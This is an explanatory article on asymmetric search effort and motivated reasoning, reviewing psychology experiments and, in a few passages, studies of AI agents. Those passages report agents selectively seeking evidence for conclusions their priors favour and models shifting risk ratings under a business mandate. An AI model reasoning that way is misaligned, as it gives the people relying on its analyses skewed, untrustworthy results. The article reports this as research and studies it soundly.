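# Asymmetric search effort as a sign of motivated reasoning in people and AI agents

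## What is asymmetric search effort?

Asymmetric search effort means accepting a welcome or expected result quickly but continuing to investigate an unwelcome or unexpected one of the same quality. Psychologists have long studied this pattern in people as a possible sign of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a particular conclusion rather than towards accuracy. More recently, researchers have looked for it in AI agents, which are language models that work in steps by running code or searching and then reading the results.

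Suppose two analysts evaluate the same tutoring scheme in two towns, and both hope it works. Their datasets are equally large and clean. The first analyst finds that test scores rose by four points, give or take two, and writes his report that afternoon. The second finds that scores fell by four points, give or take two. She looks for coding errors, drops a school with patchy attendance records, adds a control for family income and tries a different test as the outcome. By the sixth version of the analysis, the fall has disappeared, and she stops. A careful analyst might have made any of these checks, but the first analyst made none of them, so he could have missed a school with similarly patchy records.

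### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gave psychology its standard account of how this happens. She defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and divided such motives into two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use those that seem most likely to produce it.

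On this account, people cannot simply believe what they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they usually give up the conclusion they wanted. Effort matters here because the second analyst could not just ignore her result and had to work to find something wrong with it. Kunda suggests that a motivated person may ask one leading question after another (is the method faulty? is the researcher incompetent? are the results weak?) until one gives them a reason to reject the result. She compares this with the view of the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues that people reason in much the same way whatever their goals, and that their goals determine when they stop. Kunda thought that goals could also change which beliefs and rules people use.

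Effort alone is not a sign of bias. Kunda also reviews experiments on people who had no reason to prefer any answer. Those who expected to justify their judgements to others thought more carefully and used more complex strategies than those who did not. A long investigation may mean only that the investigator cares about being right, so evidence of bias has to come from comparing investigations that began with different results.

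### When to stop looking

In his 2007 essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, described the asymmetry in terms of when people stop searching. People don't get all the evidence at once, so they have to decide when they have seen enough, as a house buyer does after viewing several houses. Motivated stopping is ending the search because the best option so far is one the searcher already wants. Motivated continuation is suspending judgement and asking for more evidence because the current evidence points to an uncomfortable conclusion. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms, and Yudkowsky suggests that this may have given him a hidden motive to find the existing evidence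 insufficient.

Yudkowsky is also suspicious of people who stop searching when they have a comfortable conclusion and there is still plenty of evidence that would be quick and easy to gather. He is equally wary when the evidence leans against what the searcher wants to believe and they ask for more that is hard to gather and will take a long time. Only some of this behavior would show up as extra effort. For example, someone who calls for another ten-year study and does nothing in the meantime has continued in Yudkowsky's sense without taking any further steps.

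The psychologist Thomas Gilovich had earlier described the same double standard as a pair of questions, which *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) sets out. When people like a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?", and a little supporting evidence is enough for a yes. When they dislike a claim, they ask "Must I believe this?", and almost any flaw is enough for a no. The first question lets people stop searching early, while the second tends to make them search thoroughly. This difference in effort may not always appear, because someone asking the second question can also stop early if the first thing they check turns out to be wrong.

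The stricter question can improve reasoning. Dawson and her co-authors gave 44 students a logic puzzle that asked which two of four cards could prove a rule false. Most people fail it because they overlook one of the two. Of the students whose rule linked their own emotional style to an early death, 46% solved the puzzle, compared with 10% of those whose rule threatened somebody else. The threatened students reasoned better, so their only fault, if they had one, was being less sceptical of claims that suited them.

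### Expecting, wanting and being told

The second analyst wanted the scheme to work and probably also expected it to. Wanting a conclusion, expecting it and being instructed to favour it are different, though the literature often merges them. An expectation reflects the reasoner's prior, which is how probable the claim seemed before the evidence came in. Wanting a conclusion is what Kunda calls a directional goal. A patient can expect a bad diagnosis and still dread it.

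An instruction can give someone a side to argue for. In a 1987 experiment by Ginossar and Trope, which Kunda describes, people judged whether a car in a hit-and-run accident was green, given a witness's report and the share of green cars in the area. People usually ignore that share. Participants asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer used it, and when it was low, they gave much lower estimates of the likelihood that the car was green. Kunda counts this as a directional goal, but the participants had no stake in green cars beyond the role. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. Models working under a business mandate identified the same risks from the same evidence, but their ratings of how dangerous the situation was changed with the mandate.

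Experiments on people mostly try to vary what participants want to believe, or at least to compare people who differ in it. In a 1987 study, Kunda had participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, and women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious. *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a newer experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski that separates motivation from prior knowledge more cleanly. They used a sham personality test to assign more than 600 Americans at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Because assignment was random, the teams should not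 have differed in what they knew, but participants still accepted statements flattering to their own team more readily than statements flattering to the other.

Outside such designs, it is hard to distinguish the effects of desires from those of prior beliefs. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) calls this a problem of observational equivalence, because people often already believe what they want to be true, so either the belief or the desire could explain why they resist a piece of evidence. Celniker and Ditto tried to solve this problem in *Of preferences and priors*, a set of four studies with 4,010 participants, some of whom judged politically relevant research without knowing its results. According to Hutmacher and his co-authors, Celniker and Ditto found that beliefs and desires both contributed to the bias.

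Studies of AI agents mostly measure what a model expects to be true. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) first asked each model which of two propositions it considered more likely, with 162 comparisons in each subject area, then gave it a data-analysis task whose instructions favoured no conclusion. Yang defines motivated reasoning as selectively searching for or using evidence in favour of a conclusion that the model's prior supports. This is broader than Kunda's definition, because a model can meet Yang's without wanting anything.

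A model's motives, if it has any, are much harder to measure. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' reports of their own motivation with their behavior, partly because it is not obvious that models can describe their motivational states. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeats four studies of political reasoning on ten models. Without an assigned persona, the models did not reproduce the human pattern.

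In people, too, the effects of expectation and desire can be hard to separate. Kunda notes that in one experiment an implausible claim, that caffeine might be good for one's health, drew about as much critical scrutiny as a threatening one. She suggests that expectation and desire may work through the same process of testing a hypothesis, or that giving up a long-held belief may be unpleasant in itself, so people have some desire to see their expectations confirmed. The extra scrutiny may also be reasonable, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake.

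### The measure

Let N be the number of further steps a reasoner takes after seeing an intermediate result. Then

**asymmetric search = mean N after conflicting results − mean N after confirming results**

where the evidence is of equal quality in both cases. A conflicting result counts against what the reasoner already believes, and a confirming result counts in favour of it. For a study of wanting, the comparison is between unwelcome and welcome results instead. If a hundred analysts in the second analyst's position ran five more checks on average, and a hundred in the first's position ran one, the asymmetry would be four checks. The averages matter because a single investigation can run long for dull reasons, such as a messy file.

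N can be a count of almost anything that takes effort. Psychologists have counted the seconds people waited on a saliva test strip, but N could also be the number of retests, articles read or statistical models fitted. These units don't convert into one another. Someone who thinks for ten minutes without retesting has an N of 600 in seconds and zero in retests.

An AI agent's search effort is usually measured in tool calls. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that can run commands. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step, until it submits an answer. Each command run this way is a tool call, and the trace is the recorded sequence of calls, outputs and any visible reasoning. Yang's agents could inspect files, write and run code,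 fit models and test how robust the results were. Their traces preserved the commands, along with the model's reasoning where the model's provider exposed it.

Counting "further" steps requires a starting point, called the anchor. In an experiment on people, the anchor is often easy to set because the experimenter decides when to show the result. An agent working freely reaches its results at different moments in different runs, or never. A specification is one complete set of choices about outcome, sample, control variables and model. In the medical task, Yang placed the anchor at the first command that fitted the specification known to recover the true effect built into the data. A run that never fitted this specification had no N and was left out of the average.

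Equal quality is the hardest condition to meet, because two real studies never differ only in their conclusions. Yang kept the numbers the same and changed the frame, which is the subject matter attached to them. One version presented synthetic health records as data on alcohol and throat cancer, another presented the same records as data on COVID-19 vaccination and throat cancer, and a third used an unnamed "exposure X". A difference in N between versions therefore cannot come from the numbers, but it could still come from something the agent knows about alcohol or vaccines that would justify a different analysis.

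### Two neighbouring biases

Asymmetric updating is giving evidence of equal quality different weight according to which conclusion it favours. A little arithmetic separates it from asymmetric search. If a reasoner keeps track of the odds on a claim, and the pieces of evidence are independent, then on a logarithmic scale

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is the weight of one piece of evidence. Asymmetric updating distorts the weights. Asymmetric search changes n, the number of pieces that the reasoner collects before stopping, and it can occur even if every weight is correct.

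Researchers dispute whether people update asymmetrically. Hutmacher and his co-authors report the objections that the effect may be a statistical artefact of the experiments' design, and that a person's goals may not be able to influence the final step of revising a belief. If the second objection is right, any bias must occur earlier, while people are selecting and examining evidence, which makes search effort more important to study. The same review distinguishes a "quantity" view of motivated reasoning, in which people think harder about what they dislike, from a "quality" view, in which they think about it differently. Asymmetric search belongs to the quantity view, but both views can be true of the same person. The second analyst, for example, ran more checks and may also have picked the ones most likely to help.

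Selective exposure happens earlier, when people choose congenial sources. In the typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, half of which support that opinion or decision. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined the research and found a moderate preference of 0.36 standard deviations for the congenial side. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* translates this into 1.92 supporting items sought for every opposing one. The preference reversed when opposing information was useful for the task, as when people preparing for a debate wanted to know the other side's arguments.

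The same person can both work hard on unwelcome information, as in asymmetric search, and avoid it, as in selective exposure. In a 1981 experiment that Hart and colleagues describe, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract. Some then had to read material opposing their decision, while others began with supporting material. When they chose what to read next, the first group showed a stronger preference for supporting material than the second. The extra steps after an unwelcome result may therefore be selective too, but N is only a count of those steps and doesn't show which side they favoured.

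## Do people investigate longer when a result is unwelcome?

In most experiments that measure effort, people put more effort into examining a result they dislike than one they like. The differences are often small, though, and several of them could have causes other than motivated reasoning.

### A disliked student and a strip of paper

The classic evidence comes from Peter Ditto and David Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In their first experiment, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, believing that they would later work closely with the one they chose. One of the students was unpleasant. Participants saw the information one piece at a time and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. They needed more information to decide that the unpleasant student was the more intelligent than to decide that he was the less intelligent.

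The number of cards is a direct count of steps, so this comes close to the definition of asymmetric search. But people often assume that someone with one bad quality has others, so participants may have expected the unpleasant student to be less intelligent as well as hoping he was. The cards that made him look clever would then have been surprising as well as unwelcome, and even an unbiased person might have wanted to see more cards.

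Ditto and Lopez then told participants that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, which did not exist. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who thought green meant health, and so saw the unchanged strip as bad news, waited longer before deciding that the test was finished than people who thought green meant illness. They were also more likely to test themselves again, mentioned more irregularities in their lives that might have upset the test, and rated it as less accurate.

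The waiting times are hard to interpret because the people who got bad news were also hoping to see the strip turn green. They may have been checking an unwelcome result, or just waiting for the one they wanted. Gilbert took the second view, remarking that people will wait for good news even if it is slow to arrive. If he is right, the people who got bad news were doing little to investigate it.

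The participants were not impartial under either interpretation, however. To be sure that a strip is not going to change, a person has to watch it for as long as a change might take, whatever green means. People who thought green meant illness had just as much reason to keep watching, and perhaps more, since missing a dangerous deficiency could be a serious mistake, yet they stopped sooner. The difference in waiting times therefore suggests that people's hopes affected when they stopped. It does not show whether the disappointed people waited too long or the relieved people too briefly, or whether anybody spent the extra seconds scrutinising the test. A strip that turned green for everyone at the same moment would have been more informative, because nobody would still have been waiting for the colour and any further delay would look more like doubt.

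Retesting avoids part of this problem, because someone who takes a second test has already accepted that the first strip is finished and has to do something new. But people might retest either to check whether the first result was right or to get a better one, and their behavior differs only afterwards. Someone checking the result would believe a second bad one and might want to double-check a good one, while someone who wanted a better result would keep testing until a strip turned green and then stop. Because none of the strips could turn green, Ditto and Lopez could not see who would have stopped after a welcome retest.

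The irregularities that participants mentioned are better evidence of scrutiny, since someone who is only waiting for a colour doesn't need reasons why the test might be wrong. But participants may have come up with these reasons to justify a doubt they already had, without examining the test.

Expectation is a confound here too, because most people assume they are healthy, so a diagnosis of a deficiency is unexpected as well as unpleasant. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) make the same point about second medical opinions in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*. Patients are more likely to seek a second opinion after bad news, but a dire diagnosis is usually also rare, which gives them a good reason to doubt it.

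### Arguments people disagree with

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) is the fullest early study that timed people as they read arguments. Edwards and Smith first asked 112 University of Michigan students for their opinions on 45 statements. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them returned and read 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues such as the death penalty, hitting children and parental consent for abortion. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. For example, one argued for abolishing the death penalty because courts might sentence innocent people to death, and another argued for keeping it because an executed criminal can't commit another crime. The students decided when to move to the next screen, and a computer recorded how long they took. They then rated the argument's strength. Edwards and Smith had clearly instructed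 them to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it.

The design nearly holds argument quality constant. The same argument agreed with some students' beliefs and conflicted with others', so a badly worded argument could not by itself create the effect. The two sides' arguments also had similar average strength ratings, 3.53 and 3.57 on a seven-point scale.

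Students with firm opinions spent longer reading the argument they disagreed with on all seven issues, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On those five issues, they typically gave the opposing argument about half the strength score they gave the argument they agreed with. Reading times averaged about 12 seconds per argument, so the extra scrutiny lasted only seconds. The pattern was less consistent when Edwards and Smith included students with moderate views. Stronger disagreement then went with longer reading for nine of the 14 arguments, compared with about seven expected by chance.

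People may read an opposing argument slowly because they are looking for flaws in it, or because it is less familiar and takes longer to understand. To find out what the students were thinking, Edwards and Smith gave them three minutes on each issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. Two judges who did not know the students' opinions sorted the thoughts by whether they supported or attacked the conclusion. Students wrote more thoughts about conclusions they disagreed with, but the difference was significant on only three of the seven issues. On five issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion wrote significantly more attacks on it than students who agreed with it.

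Edwards and Smith explain these results with their disconfirmation model. When people read an argument, related beliefs come to mind automatically. They judge the argument right away if it fits those beliefs, but if it conflicts with them, they first deliberately search their memory for anything that would undermine it, and what they find lowers their opinion of the argument. Because of this search, people take longer to read opposing arguments.

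They compared this model with two simpler explanations. People may have more material in memory that supports their own side, so most of what comes to mind favours it whatever they read. Or, as Edwards and Smith read Kunda's theory, people may search their memories for support for their preferred conclusion, whichever argument they have just seen. Both explanations predict thoughts that favour a person's own side, but not more thoughts about opposing arguments than about agreeable ones, so the amount of thinking helps distinguish them from the model.

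None of this shows that the students were motivated. Edwards and Smith measured what people believed, not what they wanted to be true, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't explicitly include motivation. They leave open whether a wish to undermine the argument triggers the search. They found that the bias differed in size and form when people felt strongly about an issue, which might suggest that desire plays a role. But in the first survey, the students who felt most strongly also said they knew the most, so they may simply have had more to say.

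*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two similar studies, of 126 and 136 participants, that used arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants produced more counter-arguments to the claims they opposed and tended to accept the ones they agreed with.

Taber and Lodge found that participants examined opposing arguments more carefully than arguments they agreed with. In the same experiments, participants who could choose whose arguments to read favoured sources on their own side, a pattern called selective exposure. Outside the laboratory, people who choose their own reading may therefore seldom see the arguments they would examine most carefully.

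### When suspicion improves reasoning

Looking for flaws in an unwelcome claim can help people reason well, as in the card puzzle where students did better when the rule linked their own emotional style to an early death. In their second study, Dawson and colleagues asked 80 students to test insulting stereotypes, such as "all women are bad drivers", by choosing as many cards as they thought necessary. 52% picked the right cards when the stereotype insulted a group they belonged to, compared with 16% when it insulted another group.

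This could be because people know more about stereotypes of their own group and can more easily think of exceptions. To test this, Dawson and colleagues had other students judge flattering stereotypes, which should be just as familiar. Of the 14 students who judged a claim about their own group, 14% solved the puzzle, compared with 20% of the 10 who judged a claim about another group. These groups were small, but the results showed no sign that familiarity helped.

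It isn't clear that the threatened students worked any harder. In the earlier study everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so the threatened students did better by choosing different cards. Almost everyone in both studies chose the card that people usually get right. The whole difference came from the card people usually overlook, which could reveal an exception to the rule. Counting steps would not have shown this improvement.

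A general wish to be right seems to help much less. Dawson and colleagues note that when experimenters offer money for correct answers to this puzzle, participants tend to be highly motivated but still fail. Wanting the rule to be false helped because the puzzle requires finding an exception. The researchers doubt that the students learned anything general, because someone can think "this can't be right" without working out why looking for exceptions is a good strategy.

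The puzzle is also more conclusive than most real evidence, because a single exception proves the rule false, and if there are no exceptions the student has to accept it. Someone determined to find a weakness in a medical trial or a survey nearly always can, whether in the sample, the method or the analysis. Even so, Dawson and colleagues report that in other studies, people who disliked a claim examined the evidence carefully and then accepted the claim if the evidence was solid. So a person may search asymmetrically and still end up believing something unwelcome.

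### Choosing when to stop

When studies use arguments or medical tests as evidence, researchers can't be sure how much each piece should count. Some more recent experiments avoid this problem by giving people evidence in small, identical pieces and letting them decide when they have seen enough.

Gesiarz and colleagues built an online game with 80 rounds. In each round, participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and had to say whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each item had a 60% chance of being a television in the television factory and a 40% chance in the telephone factory. Items kept coming until the participant answered. Correct answers earned points and wrong answers lost them.

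To make one answer more welcome, the researchers picked one of the factories at random for each participant and told them they had invested in it. Participants gained points when a round took place in that factory and lost points when it took place in the other. Their answers did not affect these points, so a participant who had invested in televisions would hope to be in the television factory but would gain nothing by falsely saying so. Each round was equally likely to take place in either factory, and participants knew that chance decided which. The unwelcome answer was therefore no less probable than the welcome one, which removes the main problem with the medical tests.

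Participants started with 5,000 points, worth only 50 cents in total. Even with such low stakes, the 84 people in the main analysis saw fewer items before concluding that they were in the factory they had invested in than before concluding that they were in the other one. They also reached the welcome conclusion with a smaller share of the items supporting it. They gave the welcome answer in 53.7% of rounds, significantly more often than it was true. They were wrong 31% of the time when they were in the unwelcome factory and 25% of the time when they were in the welcome one. Gesiarz and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 92 more people.

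### How evidence adds up to a decision

People might reach welcome conclusions sooner because they lean towards them before seeing any evidence, give more weight to evidence that supports them, or demand less evidence before accepting them. Gesiarz and colleagues tried to distinguish the first two explanations using the drift-diffusion model, a standard mathematical model of simple decisions.

The idea is easiest to see with a running score. Suppose a player starts at zero, adds one for every television and subtracts one for every telephone. Each television makes the television factory 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times more likely relative to the telephone factory, and each telephone makes it 1.5 times less likely. Since the two factories start out equally likely, the score contains everything the player needs to know:

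**odds on the television factory = 1.5^score**

If the player answers "television" at +3 and "telephone" at −3, he always stops when the odds are about 3.4 to 1 in favour of his answer. He will see more items in some rounds than in others, but he treats the two answers the same way.

The drift-diffusion model is a smoother version of this score. It represents the person's current leaning as a quantity x, which changes from moment to moment:

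**change in x = drift + random noise**

The noise reflects the fact that people don't keep a perfect count. The process has three main parts:

- The **starting point** is the value of x before any evidence arrives. In the version used here, it is a fraction of the distance between the two possible answers, so 0.5 is exactly halfway and anything higher is closer to the welcome answer.
- The **drift** is the average speed and direction in which the evidence pushes x. Clear evidence produces a strong drift, and mixed evidence produces a weak one.
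- The **thresholds** are the two values at which the person stops and answers. Setting them further apart makes decisions slower but usually more accurate.

With a biased starting point, the welcome answer needs less evidence. If the player with thresholds of +3 and −3 began at +1, he would need a lead of only two televisions to say "television", but a lead of four telephones to say "telephone". This bias matters most for quick decisions, because an initial advantage of one means little after a long run of evidence. If the drift is biased instead, x moves faster towards the welcome answer throughout the round, so watching for longer doesn't necessarily correct the mistake.

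Gesiarz and colleagues fitted six versions of the model to the participants' answers and response times. The best version had both biases. Its estimated starting point was 0.512 (95% interval 0.506 to 0.519), a very small but real head start over the neutral value of 0.5. The starting point favoured the welcome answer in 62% of participants, and the drift bias appeared in 87%. When the researchers used half the rounds to predict the other half, the version with both biases did slightly better than the one with neither, with an average error of 0.098 in predicting people's answers, compared with 0.110.

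These estimates identify the psychological cause less clearly than the parameter names suggest. The model's predictions depend only on the distance from x's starting point to each threshold. A player who starts at +1 with thresholds of +3 and −3 therefore behaves exactly like one who starts at zero with thresholds of +2 and −4. The first player has an optimistic prior, while the second has no prior leaning but accepts weaker evidence for the answer he likes. The second player is the kind Gilovich had in mind when he contrasted "Can I believe this?" with "Must I believe this?", but data from the game can't distinguish the two players.

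The drift bias is also ambiguous. Gesiarz and colleagues interpret it as people giving more credence to desirable evidence. But in the best-fitting version of the model, the extra drift was the same size whether the evidence in a round was strong or weak. A constant pull towards the welcome answer, whichever televisions or telephones appeared, would produce the same result.

If people give welcome evidence more weight, they can stop searching sooner at a welcome answer even when they apply the same stopping rule to both answers. For example, a person who always stops when she is 80% sure might need fewer pieces of evidence to become 80% sure of the answer she prefers. So when researchers find that people stop sooner at conclusions they like, they can't assume that the bias lies in the decision to stop.

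The extra weight might come from what people see, what they pay attention to or what they remember, and Gesiarz and colleagues could only speculate about which. Four experiments in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (2026) suggest that attention is a plausible source. The researchers tracked where people looked and separated changes in perception from changes in responses. Rewards changed both how people responded and where they looked, and where they looked explained the differences in how well they could see. The factory game did not track eye movements, but its players might also have seen every item correctly while watching more closely for the one they wanted.

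### Looking for more after bad news

In the factory game, the researchers compared how many items people saw before reaching each conclusion. *Fishing for Good News*, by the economists Si Chen and Carl Heese, looked more directly at what people do after a discouraging result. Participants could benefit from a selfish choice but did not know whether it would harm someone else. Before choosing, they could gather information about the harm piece by piece. The temptation to be selfish made them more likely to keep gathering information when what they had seen so far suggested harm, and more likely to stop when it suggested no harm.

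Chen and Heese's experiment is close to the definition of asymmetric search because it concerns whether people keep looking after an intermediate result. Its participants wanted to do something profitable and still think well of themselves, whereas participants in the factory game wanted to be in a particular factory. Information that the profitable choice was harmless let them do both. They could have behaved this way even if they weighed every piece of information correctly, because they only had to stop at a convenient moment.

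Some similar evidence comes from people betting on real events. Ko, Hansch and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Prior Beliefs and Outcomes on Information Processing*, had finance students at Pennsylvania State University bet on which of two similar stocks would do better over the following week. Each week for six weeks, students had $10 to divide between this bet, a game of pure chance and cash. They also reported whether they had come across any new information about either stock. They reported new information more often after losing the stock bet than after winning it.

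On average, the students described the news about their chosen stock more favorably when it had just lost than when it had just won. They were also more likely to bet on it again after a loss. Ko and colleagues take this as evidence that the students were not just consoling themselves, since they were willing to risk money on what they said. But some students may have thought that a stock that had done badly was due to recover, which would lead them to bet on it again even if they read the news without bias.

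It is also unclear whether the students looked for more news after a loss or remembered more of what they had seen. Looking for more could have been sensible, because someone who has just lost money on a stock has a decision to reconsider. The direction of their reports is harder to justify than their number.

### What seconds, retests and draws measure

Time spent on a result is easy to record but hard to interpret. A person who takes 20 seconds over an unwelcome result may be looking for errors, struggling to understand it, feeling upset or hoping it will change. Researchers can ask people what they were thinking, as Edwards and Smith did, but people then have to produce thoughts on request and may report some that did not occur to them earlier. Time was much easier to interpret in the factory game because items appeared at a steady pace, so the time people took was almost perfectly correlated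 with the number of items they saw (0.99).

Retests are more deliberate, take some effort, and are usually easy to identify. But counting them misses people who doubt a result without acting on the doubt, and a single retest could be an attempt to find the truth or to get a different answer. To tell which, researchers need to know what people do after the retest, particularly whether they stop searching sooner when the second result is welcome.

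With draws, such as the items on the conveyor belt, researchers know exactly how much each one should count. They can work out what an unbiased person would believe at every point and compare it with what participants did. But draws leave participants little to investigate. A player in the factory game can wait for another television but has no reason to ask whether the last one was really a television or whether somebody recorded it incorrectly.

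In practice, people who dislike a result often question the evidence they already have. The analyst who found that tutoring lowered test scores went back over her scores, dropped a school and changed the analysis, rather than collecting scores from more children. A new observation adds a weight to the sum of evidence, while a check like hers can shrink or remove a weight already in it. The experiments on stopping show how people decide whether to gather more evidence, but they show much less about how people decide which existing evidence to throw away.

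## Do scientists check unexpected results harder than expected ones?

Scientists probably do check unexpected results harder, but the most direct experiment found only a small difference. Most other evidence is indirect. Scientists rarely report how often they reran an analysis or reread their code, so researchers have mostly studied the mistakes left in published papers.

Suppose a group of scientists makes 200 recording and calculation errors, half of which favour their hypothesis and half of which count against it. If they catch 70 of the unfavourable errors but only 40 of the favourable ones, 30 unfavourable and 60 favourable errors remain, so two-thirds of the remaining errors favour the hypothesis. If they had checked everything equally hard, the split would be even. Asymmetric search should therefore leave more favourable errors than unfavourable ones. But the same imbalance could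 arise if scientists make more favourable errors in the first place, or if journals prefer the papers that contain them.

### Which way the errors lean

In 1978 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies in which a mechanical device had recorded the same responses as a human observer. According to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, more than 300 observers made roughly 140,000 observations, and about two-thirds of their recording errors favoured their own hypothesis. Because the devices showed what had really happened, this is unusually good evidence that errors tend to favour the observer's hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that scientists check unexpected results harder, because an observer who expects a certain response may mishear the actual one before there is any result to check.

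Psychology papers usually print a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, and by convention they call a result significant if this is below 0.05. They also print the numbers behind it, so anyone can redo the calculation. In *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, Bakker and Wicherts (2011) recalculated the results in 281 articles. About 18% of the results were wrong, and about 15% of the articles had at least one result that changed from significant to nonsignificant, or the reverse, on recalculation. The errors often matched what the researchers expected. Bakker and Wicherts asked the researchers for their raw data to find out how the errors arose, but only 24% sent it, according to a passage quoted by Gelman (2011) in *More bad news*.

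In a related study, *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence and the Quality of Reporting of Statistical Results*, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011) found 49 misreported p-values among 1,148, and 47 of them were too small, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. Some of this imbalance comes from how the researchers counted errors. They only examined results that the papers presented as significant, so they could not have found a significant result misreported as nonsignificant. And an author who writes "p < 0.05" when the true value is 0.001 understates the evidence, but this does not count as an error because the statement is true.

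In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a program they had written to recalculate 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles. They found errors that changed the conclusion in 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. This is a much smaller imbalance than 47 out of 49, and journals could have caused some of it, since a study that wrongly appears significant may be easier to publish. Journals don't select student theses for publication, but the evidence from them is limited. In *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*, only four errors changed a conclusion, and three of them favoured significance.

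Some of these errors may not be oversights. An author who rounds a p-value of 0.054 down to 0.05, for example, may have checked the number carefully. *The Search for Significance*, an analysis of p-values in experimental psychology, suggests that authors choose significance thresholds and one-sided or two-sided tests to their advantage, perhaps without realising it.

### The same mistake with different results

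Experiments can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same mistake and changing only the result that accompanies it. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes the first such experiment, a 1977 study in which Michael Mahoney asked experts in behavior modification to review a manuscript about how rewards affect motivation. He randomly gave them one of five versions with identical methods but different findings. The manuscript contained a typographical mistake that he had not intended, and reviewers were significantly more likely to notice it when they disliked the results. However, the reviewers were checking someone else's work, and people may treat their own work differently.

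Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested applicants for research jobs and fellowships at the World Bank on their own analyses of data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. The applicants first read about six real trials of similar programmes that had all raised test scores. More than 87% then predicted an effect within the range found in those trials.

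In the test-score column, 99 meant that the score was missing, as the accompanying notes explained. Applicants who removed the 99s would find that the programme had almost no effect. Those who left them in would find a clear effect, which Ferman and Finamor had arranged to be positive in one state and negative in the other. Each applicant analysed both states in random order, so some met the expected wrong answer first and others met the unexpected one first.

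Among the 788 applicants in the main analysis, 7.8% of those whose first answer would have been the expected one noticed the problem straight away, compared with 8.8% of those whose first answer would have been unexpected. Ferman and Finamor had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). They later added an unplanned comparison of how many applicants noticed the problem only when they reached the second state. Combining the two comparisons gave a more precise estimate, a difference of 1.4 percentage points (p = 0.051), which is the basis for their headline figure of "almost 20%" more detection. Applicants with better coding skills found the problem more often but showed no sign of being less affected by their expectations.

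A difference of 1.4 percentage points would hardly change the balance of errors in print. If equal numbers of mistakes produced expected and unexpected results, and people caught 7.8% of those behind expected results and 9.2% of those behind unexpected ones, 50.4% of the remaining mistakes would favour the expected result, far below Rosenthal's two-thirds. The gap could be larger in real research, because scientists who spend months on a paper have many more chances to become suspicious than an applicant doing a test. It could also be larger when scientists want a particular answer, since the applicants expected the programme to work but had no obvious reason to care whether it did.

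### Opposed teams with the same data

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examines people who care about the answer. It reanalyses an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before they started, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams reported 1,253 statistical models in total.

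On average, teams that favoured immigration estimated a slightly positive effect on support for welfare (0.014) and teams that opposed it a slightly negative one (−0.019). After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, the gap grew to 0.085. They traced about two-thirds of it to five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year. No single choice explained much, but certain combinations produced strongly negative estimates, and only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that produced the most negative ones. Other participants, who reviewed the methods without seeing the results, gave teams at both extremes lower average marks than moderate teams.

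Only nine teams opposed immigration, and the result is disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argued that they depended on a coding error, which effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that went against the hypothesis. With their correction, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and no reason to change their conclusions.

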